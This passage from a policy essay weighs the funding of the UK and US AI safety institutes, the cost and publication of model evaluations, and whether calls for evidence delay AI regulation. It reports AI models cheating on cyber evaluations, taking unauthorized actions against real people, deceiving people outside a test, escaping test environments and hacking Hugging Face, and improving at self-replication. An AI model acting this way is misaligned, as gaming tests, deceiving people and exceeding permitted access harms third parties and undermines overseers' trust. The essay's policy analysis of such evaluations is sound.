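Funders' interests are also a concern here. Donors to the RAND center that produced the break-even study include Founders Pledge, which also paid for the CNAS report, and Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, both major funders of AI safety research. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings. Break-even analysis also makes an estimator's preferences easier to spot than most methods do, because readers can redo the calculation with their own assumptions.

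Evaluations rarely prevent harm on their own, so evidence-first policy should judge them by how much they improve decisions. Suppose the wrong decision about an AI law would cost society $10 billion, through either needless compliance or a preventable accident. Tests costing $84 million would pay for themselves if they raised the chance of the right decision by just under 1 percentage point. If officials would make the same decision regardless of the results, the tests would have no value as a guide to legislation, although developers might still use them to fix their models.

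## What the institutes have produced with their money

UK AISI and CAISI have both produced evidence that lawmakers could use, and much of it cost little to collect. In tests that UK AISI published in December 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168 per run. Building the network took five months and outside specialists, so it must have cost far more than the runs. CAISI has published useful evaluations of Chinese models on a much smaller budget. But in June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing, and CAISI has had no permanent director since July.

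To produce evidence with its budget, an institute has to hire experts, get access to models, and build and run tests. It then has to publish the results or get them to officials some other way. More money would help most with hiring and building tests, and least with publishing.

### Hiring experts

UK AISI grew quickly once it had money. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and now has more than 100, according to updates on its website. It also recruited Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. Between them, they have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

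CAISI has also attracted good people, including Paul Christiano, now its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center's technical staff are widely considered some of the strongest in Washington. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the article's sympathy for the center is unsurprising.

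The center has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

The department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership, which is a reason for choosing Fall but doesn't explain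 why the department changed its mind about Burns.

Fall resigned as head of the center after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the resignation on July 21, the same week Michael Kratsios told the House science committee that the center could use more resources. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became the center's acting director and still held both jobs in November. A higher salary might keep a researcher with an offer from a private company, but it would not have kept Burns in the post.

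### Getting access to models

Access to models costs an institute very little, but developers can refuse or limit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI released the model within days. A larger budget would have let the institute run more tests in those four days, but would not have entitled it to more time.

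UK AISI and CAISI met a different obstacle in July, when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 but had not yet published its weights, which would let anyone run it on their own computers. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's hosting setup allowed the institutes to run only some of their tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single public set of 41 tasks, so their estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

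In the limited tests, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the 41 tasks, ahead of the best open model from June, which scored 24 percent. It never achieved the most serious kind of result, which the leading models reached on 20 of the tasks on average. The institutes also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It completed all the steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

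The institutes published their assessment on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. The assessment came early enough to inform a decision, but neither government had any say in what Moonshot did.

In the United States, access to models has also become harder for outsiders to track. In May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, a section on CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer's sources said testing had continued, so the center probably kept its access.

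### Building the tests

Most of the cost of an evaluation comes before anyone runs it. Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest test of hacking ability, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulated networks, Zero Energy has no deliberate weakness for models to find. The aim was to see whether a model could discover a way in by itself, according to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

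If ten people worked on the network full time, at a generous £200,000 each per year in pay and employment costs, their work would have cost:

10 × £200,000 × 5/12 = about £830,000

That is about $1.1 million, before any payment to SpecterOps. Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000. The number of people is a guess, but even two people working for five months would have cost more than 100 times as much as the runs.

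GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents this as a rapid advance since April. The institute, a public body, also checked OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the company's highest rating for hacking ability, and concluded that the results supported it.

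Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the test. Nobody was defending the network, it had no cloud systems or real users, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could break into a real company undetected. The institute, however, regards its results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, since a model may have abilities that one test doesn't reveal.

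UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. The Last Ones had become easier almost as fast. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. By late July, four publicly released closed models and Kimi K3 had solved it at least once. The institute plans a new version of Zero Energy that will separate breaking into a network from moving around inside it.

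Money is the main limit on this work, because it pays for the people who build each new test. A private company with a large budget can hire SpecterOps, but some of the expertise, such as the National Cyber Security Centre's, is not for sale.

### Running the tests

Once a test exists, it is cheap to run. The table gives the cost of a single run on one of UK AISI's simulated networks. The figures for the older and open models come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and assume that a run uses 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

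| Model | Test | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | $429 (median) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 (median) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Earlier networks | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Earlier networks | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | Earlier networks | $1.19 |

The comparison of open and closed models was good value for money. UK AISI found that leading open models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. When a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, a government can use that figure to judge how long its hospitals and power companies have to prepare before open models have it too.

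The cost of running tests could rise. The institute has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a test run with little of it may understate what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol might have got into Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached its answer.

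Security has been a more serious limit than the price of computing. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of seven models to which it had given open internet access. Within about an hour, it had ended the runs, halted related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

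The institute could easily afford the runs, but it lacked live monitoring, which costs money. It also had not reconsidered its policy on internet access as models improved, though that was a matter of judgment rather than money. For Zero Energy it kept internet access off, which was safer but somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker would be online.

The incident was also a finding, because UK AISI had never before seen a model deceive people outside a test so clearly without being prompted to. The institute published an account of its own mistakes and then, in October, a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

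### Publishing the results

For its first two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies, as it acknowledges in UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published a summary of tests on more than 30 models, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers used automatically graded questions, long written tasks, simulated environments and studies with human participants, and generally repeated each task ten times per model. Their main findings were:

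- **Hacking:** Models completed 50 percent of apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubled about every eight months.
- **Biology:** Experts with PhDs scored 38 percent on a set of open-ended questions. The best models scored up to 60 percent higher than that, or about 61 percent.
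- **Safeguards:** Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. The testers still found weaknesses in every system they examined.
- **Loss of control:** Success on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. There was no evidence of models trying this spontaneously.

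Most of these figures are test scores, but one experiment in the report comes closer to measuring the help a criminal might get. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet. The stated range is 2.8 to 7.9, presumably a 95 percent confidence interval, so the effect is large even at the low end. Writing a good plan is still much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory.

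The report also became outdated quickly. By May 2026 the institute had found that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

CAISI's public record is shorter. In late 2024 it worked with UK AISI to evaluate Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Its better-known work since then concerns Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. It later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but that it still trailed the leading American models and was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In May 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. A legislator worried that regulation would let China take the lead in AI would find these results useful.

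Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported the ban on June 9, a week after Trump's executive order on AI security. The executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

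Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems.

The halt was partial, because NIST published the Kimi K3 assessment in July. In an August 13 letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained more narrowly that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The AI Action Plan had directed the center to study those subjects and to publish "as appropriate". Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain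 the halt, the changes of director and the missing testing agreements by September 1.

In November the center was still not publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about it. In a statement, it instead mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and the risk report he had commissioned, and promised continued American leadership.

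National security is the most likely reason for the halt. The Wall Street Journal's headline referred to growing national-security concerns, and a detailed account of which model is best at which kind of attack could help an attacker. UK AISI has the same problem, and it keeps the details of its most sensitive tests secret but publishes many of the scores. CAISI could do the same, so security is a good reason to withhold methods and some results, but a poor one to withhold nearly everything.

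### Reaching the people who decide

UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says officials will use the institute's findings "to inform policy decisions". This has not led to a law so far, although Andy Burnham's warning in November drew on a briefing from the institute.

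UK AISI's findings may have had more effect on companies. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. A developer that learns of a flaw before release can fix it without waiting for legislation. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish.

CAISI has had little influence in Washington. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI's evaluations seem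 to have made little difference. No official or company is legally required to heed them, and a bigger budget would not change that.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the center has an informal reporting line to the White House. This may bring the center closer to such decisions. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

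The hope for more prominence is reasonable, given how little attention the center's tests received in the Mythos decision, but the hope for more money is weaker because the president had already requested an increase and Congress has to approve it. Members of both parties have asked why the center stopped publishing, and some may be less willing to fund an office whose work they can't see.

Informal reporting can also make it harder for Congress to learn whether the White House asked for changes to a finding. Under a formal arrangement, there would probably be a record that Congress could request, but a conversation between officials may not leave one.

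### What a larger budget would change

One argument that current budgets are adequate is that the institutes have already learned a great deal. The argument is strong for Britain, although UK AISI's budget is small only by the industry's standards. It is harder to make for CAISI, because its most informative recent assessment, of Kimi K3, was joint work with the British.

The findings also cluster where testing is cheapest. Of about 40 items that UK AISI posted on its website between February and late October 2026, more than ten concern hacking, where a computer can run the test and often grade it. The institute labelled only two as chemistry and biology. It may be keeping most of that work secret, but studies with human participants or real laboratories are also much slower and more expensive than tests run by computer. A small budget can therefore produce plenty of evidence on one risk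 and leave another poorly understood.

It goes too far to argue the opposite, that more money for CAISI would be wasted while its results stay secret and its directors keep leaving. Officials can act on secret results, and UK AISI worked mostly in private for two years before it released its summary. A White House official could lift the publication halt in a day, but hiring a team and building good tests takes a year or more. If Congress waits for the politics to improve before it funds the center, the center will have less to publish when they do.

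The argument applies more strongly to legislators. If the halt continues, Congress could pay for the eight evaluations that NIST has promised to publish in FY2027 without learning the results, unless members get classified briefings. The House authorization bill would leave publication to the center's director, but the center currently has no permanent director. Congress could instead make the extra money conditional on a public summary of each evaluation, with the sensitive details removed.

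## Whether the funding record shows that calls for evidence serve delay

Critics of evidence-first policy can turn the funding record into an accusation:

1. A government says that binding rules on AI must wait for better evidence of the risks.
2. Much of that evidence will come only from publicly funded research.
3. The government could pay for the research and does not.
4. Its call for evidence therefore works as delay, whatever its officials intend.

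The conclusion is about the effect of calls for evidence, so it can be true even if the officials making them are sincere. It also does not establish whether the delay is harmful. Delaying a bad rule is useful, and supporters of evidence-first policy would say that is why governments should wait.

### The historical case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the best-developed version of the charge in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, although they focus more on disclosure than on budgets. They accept that policy needs evidence but object to demanding so much of it that a legislature rejects the rules that would supply it.

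One example from Casper and colleagues is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it. If legislators refuse to require such reports until they have evidence of danger, they may never get the evidence, because it would be in the reports. Casper and colleagues add that a good safety record can mislead. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had neglected warnings partly because it had flown nine successful missions.

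Their historical cases are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They argue that in each case industry promoted biased science and told the public that too little was known to act. They invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, and another is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer opposing action on climate change. The third is from a 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

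The similarity between the quotations proves little. A demand for more evidence was unreasonable in 1965, a year after the US surgeon general had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, but it may be reasonable for a technology whose worst harms nobody has seen. Lofgren's attempt in June 2026 to get CAISI a larger budget also counts against the comparison, because it suggests she did not want the evidence to stay thin. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also use tobacco and oil as case studies in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, but say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives.

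Of the four cases, acid rain is the hardest to fit into an argument about funding. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year federal research program on it, which cost more than $500 million. For most of the decade, the Reagan administration cited the need for further research, and the program's final assessment came too late to have much influence on the law Congress passed in 1990. Generous funding therefore doesn't prove good faith, because an official can also use a large research program to put off a decision.

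### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, such as releasing a model with a certain ability. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to keep records. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding of the risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules improve that understanding.

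They propose 15 measures of this second kind. Governments would set up research institutes. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, have independent experts do the same, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. Developers would also document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and courts could compare a defendant's safety records with those of its competitors.

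A duty to document dangers would change what companies write down. Lawyers commonly warn businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw can end up in front of a jury, so without such a duty, a company has a reason to keep dangers out of its files.

Of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues list, only the institutes depend mainly on a research budget. When they scored governments in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine measures fully and five in part. Britain had only its institute, and the United States had its institute and partial credit for two proposals it had not enacted. The scores are out of date, but they show that a budget can measure little of this agenda, since Britain could have doubled UK AISI's funding and still scored one out of 15.

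The paper may dismiss the costs too quickly. It calls the risk of burdening the wrong company with paperwork "practically negligible", which is more plausible for registering a model than for commissioning an outside risk assessment. It has a better answer to the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. If disclosure does lead to them, it will be because the information persuaded legislators, and someone who wants policy to follow evidence can hardly object to that.

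### When waiting a year pays

A small model shows how funding affects the case for waiting. Suppose a government can pass a rule now or wait a year. Let *q* be the chance that decisive evidence arrives during the year, *G* the gain from a rule that fits the evidence better, and *h* the expected harm from a year without the rule. Waiting pays if:

*q* × *G* > *h*

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a better rule would be worth $5 billion and a year's delay would cause $1 billion of expected harm.

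| | Well-funded research | Barely funded research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of decisive evidence (*q*) | 40 percent | 5 percent |
| Expected gain from waiting (*q* × *G*) | $2 billion | $250 million |
| Expected harm from waiting (*h*) | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Better choice | Wait | Pass the rule now |

Waiting breaks even when *q* is 20 percent. Two governments facing the same danger could therefore both be right to make opposite choices because one funds research and the other doesn't. If a government is going to wait in any case, raising *q* from 5 to 40 percent is worth $1.75 billion, many times the budget of any AI institute.

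Under the model, a government can also wait and spend little without contradicting itself. If its officials think that a year's delay would cause only $100 million of expected harm, a 5 percent chance of decisive evidence is enough to justify waiting. Their real reason would then be that they think the danger is small. They ought to say so, because voters and researchers could dispute that estimate much more easily than a call for more evidence.

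The model is misleading in several ways. It covers one year, but governments can make the same choice repeatedly. If decisive evidence has a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, there is a 60 percent chance that none will have arrived after ten years. The expected harm may grow over that time as AI systems become more capable.

It also treats *q* as a fact about research, but *q* depends just as much on the government. If ministers have never said what result would change their minds, no result is certain to be decisive, and *q* could be close to zero at any level of funding. In a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy, Transformer proposed that governments, companies and experts agree in advance which protections must be in place if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Until a model showed that ability, companies would only have to make a plan and keep testing. Transformer suggested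 doubting the motives of anyone who calls for evidence-based rules but refuses to name such a trigger. Willingness to name a trigger is a better test of sincerity than a budget, though it relies on evaluations good enough to detect the ability in time.

A law of this kind would also avoid the choice in the model between a full rule now and no rule for a year. A modest reporting law would do the same, and it could raise *q* while the government decides on anything stricter.

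The word "waiting" is a less obvious problem. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) use it to mean learning about a technology's dangers as time passes, while its scale stays fixed. People can also learn by doing, as a company expands the technology, which it can never shrink afterward. Doing risks irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection against what it doesn't know about the company is a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, revised as information arrives.

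The result concerns an idealized regulator that can enforce such a cap, so it does not settle what any real government should do. But the distinction matters here because AI companies do not keep their models at a fixed scale while a legislature waits. A government that postpones rules is therefore learning by doing, and the usual argument that caution keeps options open supports slowing the technology at least as well as delaying regulation.

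Climate economists face a similar problem. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be the best policy when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point could come soon. AI risks also differ in how quickly scientists can learn about them. UK AISI can test a new model's hacking ability within days, but studies of whether AI helps people carry out dangerous laboratory work take much longer. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for biological risks than for hacking, unless the biological risks are also developing more slowly.

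### Who asks for evidence and who sets the budget

The third premise treats a government as a single actor, but many people who ask for evidence, including Newsom and the academics, do not control the budgets that would pay for it.

Some of the academics did ask for public money. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They also wanted investment in understanding AI's risks to grow as the technology advanced, and they urged policymakers to put resources into that research, but did not name a sum.

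Casper and colleagues consider the statement's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. They also found that five of the 17 signatories had ties to companies, including Meta, that the statement did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without giving details. These ties are a good reason to read the statement skeptically. But the statement also calls for more risk research and public reporting of incidents, which a lobbyist who wanted to keep legislators ignorant would be unlikely to request.

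In a Stanford HAI interview, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani acknowledged that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct governance. He responds that policy should speed up the production of evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want.

The division of powers is a better defense for individuals than for institutions against the charge that they call for evidence to delay regulation. If members of Congress who want evidence keep failing to get the research funded, Congress as a whole still produces neither the evidence nor the regulation.

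### Who should pay

Another reply is that taxpayers shouldn't have to fund this research, because AI companies create the risks and keep most of the profits. The companies also have the models and much of the expertise. Drug companies already fund safety research on their own products.

The principle is fair, but whoever pays for a test usually gains influence over it. Casper and colleagues cite research that found most of the academic computer scientists it studied had at some point worked for large technology companies or been funded by them. If companies also choose the auditors, legislators will have good reason to doubt favorable results.

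The companies that pay for research need not choose the researchers. A public agency could collect a fee from developers and spend it on testers it selects. Companies would then pay for routine tests of their own models, while taxpayers would pay for the permanent staff who design classified tests, check companies' claims and study questions that no developer wants to ask. This division seems better than relying entirely on industry or public money, since the industry would pay most of the growing cost while public officials would still make the judgments.

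Making companies pay for the evidence would require a law. A government can't reject public funding on the grounds that companies should pay and then decline to make them pay. The third premise is therefore stronger as "the government neither funds the evidence nor requires companies to produce it." This doesn't apply to the EU, which has a small research budget but places a duty on companies through its AI Act. Nor does it apply to Britain, which funds UK AISI but has no comparable duty on developers. The US federal government does little of either, and some states have acted in its place.

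### What disclosure laws have produced

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed. Its strictest rules apply to large frontier developers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, they must publish a safety framework, keep it up to date, and release a report with each new model. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not lie about these risks and must report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers.

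New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it.

These laws cost little, but states would have to pay people to read the reports. Twelve specialists would cost a state about $4.2 million a year at the $351,000 per employee that the Institute for Progress assumed for CAISI. Legislators could learn things from the reports that no grant-funded research would uncover, such as what a company's own staff think of a model it has not released.

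In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) see producing evidence as SB 53's main purpose. They describe it as a first step, and want California to get better at evaluating models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Several of them also worked on the expert report that shaped the law, so they are partly judging their own advice.

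In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. These events were the first serious test of SB 53, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of them triggered the law. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Legislators had narrowed the reporting duty before the bill passed, so an escape or a hack must be reported mainly when someone is physically hurt. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

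The failure was in the definition of an incident, which is easy to change. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against the law a year earlier, asked California to cover attempts by AI systems to get past another company's security and reach confidential information. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the company might also want to hinder its competitors, but the proposal would fill a real gap either way.

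Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Companies can comply with a disclosure law and say very little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) recounts how OpenAI and Google posted short, general descriptions under another California law, on training data. SB 53 also doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer could understate the risks of a model that nobody else can examine. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises this possibility but argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because false claims would stay on the written record. The record gives some protection against lying, but less against a company that hasn't looked hard for problems. Checking whether a company has done so takes skilled public testers, so disclosure laws reduce the need for public funding but don't remove it.

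California also provides the best example of a call for evidence that led to action. After the July incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his office announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight. His demand for evidence delayed those rules by at least two years. SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, told Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. But Newsom changed course within two months of the evidence arriving, which is hard to explain if he had only wanted an excuse for delay.

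### Whether more money would help

If money is not the main limit on evidence, a government that refuses to spend more causes little delay. This argument has some merit, because a larger budget would not give UK AISI a legal right to examine models or lift the halt on CAISI's publications.

But governments control most of these other limits too. Parliament could give UK AISI a right of access, and the White House could let CAISI publish. So the reply moves the charge of delay from funding to other government decisions. In the American case, the charge may even be stronger, since publishing a finished study takes less effort than funding a new one.

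A different objection is that legislators already have enough evidence. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made this objection in a 2024 statement about the Senate forums that led to the $32 billion roadmap. They said the senators had "mountains of evidence" and used the forums to stall. If they are right, the second premise is false and research funding is irrelevant. A large research program could then become another reason to wait, as it did with acid rain.

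Whether they were right depends on the harm. In 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues drew on an international scientific review to identify clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations. They described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as partial but growing. They noted, for example, that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. They also pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

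Since then, hacking has mostly moved into the first group. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe it as a once hypothetical risk that is now documented, because models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. The evidence on biological weapons still comes mostly from tests and studies of planning.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the rule. A duty to report incidents needs very little, because it does limited damage if the danger turns out to be small. A licensing system needs a lot more, because it could keep a useful model off the market. The evidence available by late 2026 is ample to justify incident reporting and a requirement to test models for hacking ability before release. It is thinner for rules aimed at biological risks, where public research money would still make a large difference.

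### Britain

The charge that calls for evidence serve delay does not, in its original form, hold for Britain. Ministers said in 2023 and 2024 that legislation should wait until the risks were better understood, but they also built the best-funded institute of its kind. The 13 percent cut in 2026 was a poor decision for a government that still said it was undecided, though a promise of £120 million followed within months.

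Calls for evidence have still delayed regulation. The institute's warnings reached the prime minister, but Britain has no AI bill, and ministers now give other reasons for not having one. They never named a finding that would lead them to legislate, so more research alone could not bring a law closer. Britain does not even have a duty to report incidents, which would cost the Treasury almost nothing.

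The changing reasons don't establish that Sunak's call for evidence was a pretext. Three prime ministers from two parties have held office since the white paper, and a successor's reluctance is weak evidence of what he believed. His £100 million is the best evidence of his motive, and it suggests that he meant what he said. His successors can be criticized for acting no faster than he did, even though they had more evidence.

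### The United States

The third premise fits the United States much better. Congress has kept CAISI's funding at $10 million a year while the center's duties and the industry have grown. No federal law requires frontier developers to disclose what they know about severe risks. Federal legislators therefore depend heavily on state laws, company announcements and British tests for information about these risks.

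Underfunding prolongs the uncertainty in Washington, but it is not clear that a call for evidence is holding up the law. The Trump administration mostly opposes regulation because it might slow American companies, and it would probably hold that view however much evidence CAISI produced. Some members of Congress have asked for evidence, but those most involved, such as Lofgren and Obernolte, have also tried to get CAISI more money.

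The budget is also weak evidence of a motive to delay. Congress missed its budget deadlines for the whole government, and legislatures tend to spend too little on gathering evidence even when nobody benefits from ignorance. The president's request for $27 million also suggests that he wasn't trying to deprive the testing center of money. The halt on publishing seems to be stronger evidence of such a motive, because national security would hardly justify withholding studies of propaganda in Chinese models.

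The effort to override state AI laws may provide a better test of motive. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount how weaker federal tobacco rules displaced stronger state ones while the industry disputed the science. A federal law that replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act with equally strong reporting duties would preserve the evidence those state laws provide. If Congress struck them down without replacing them, it would remove a source of evidence that costs federal taxpayers nothing, so its members could not cite a tight budget as the reason.
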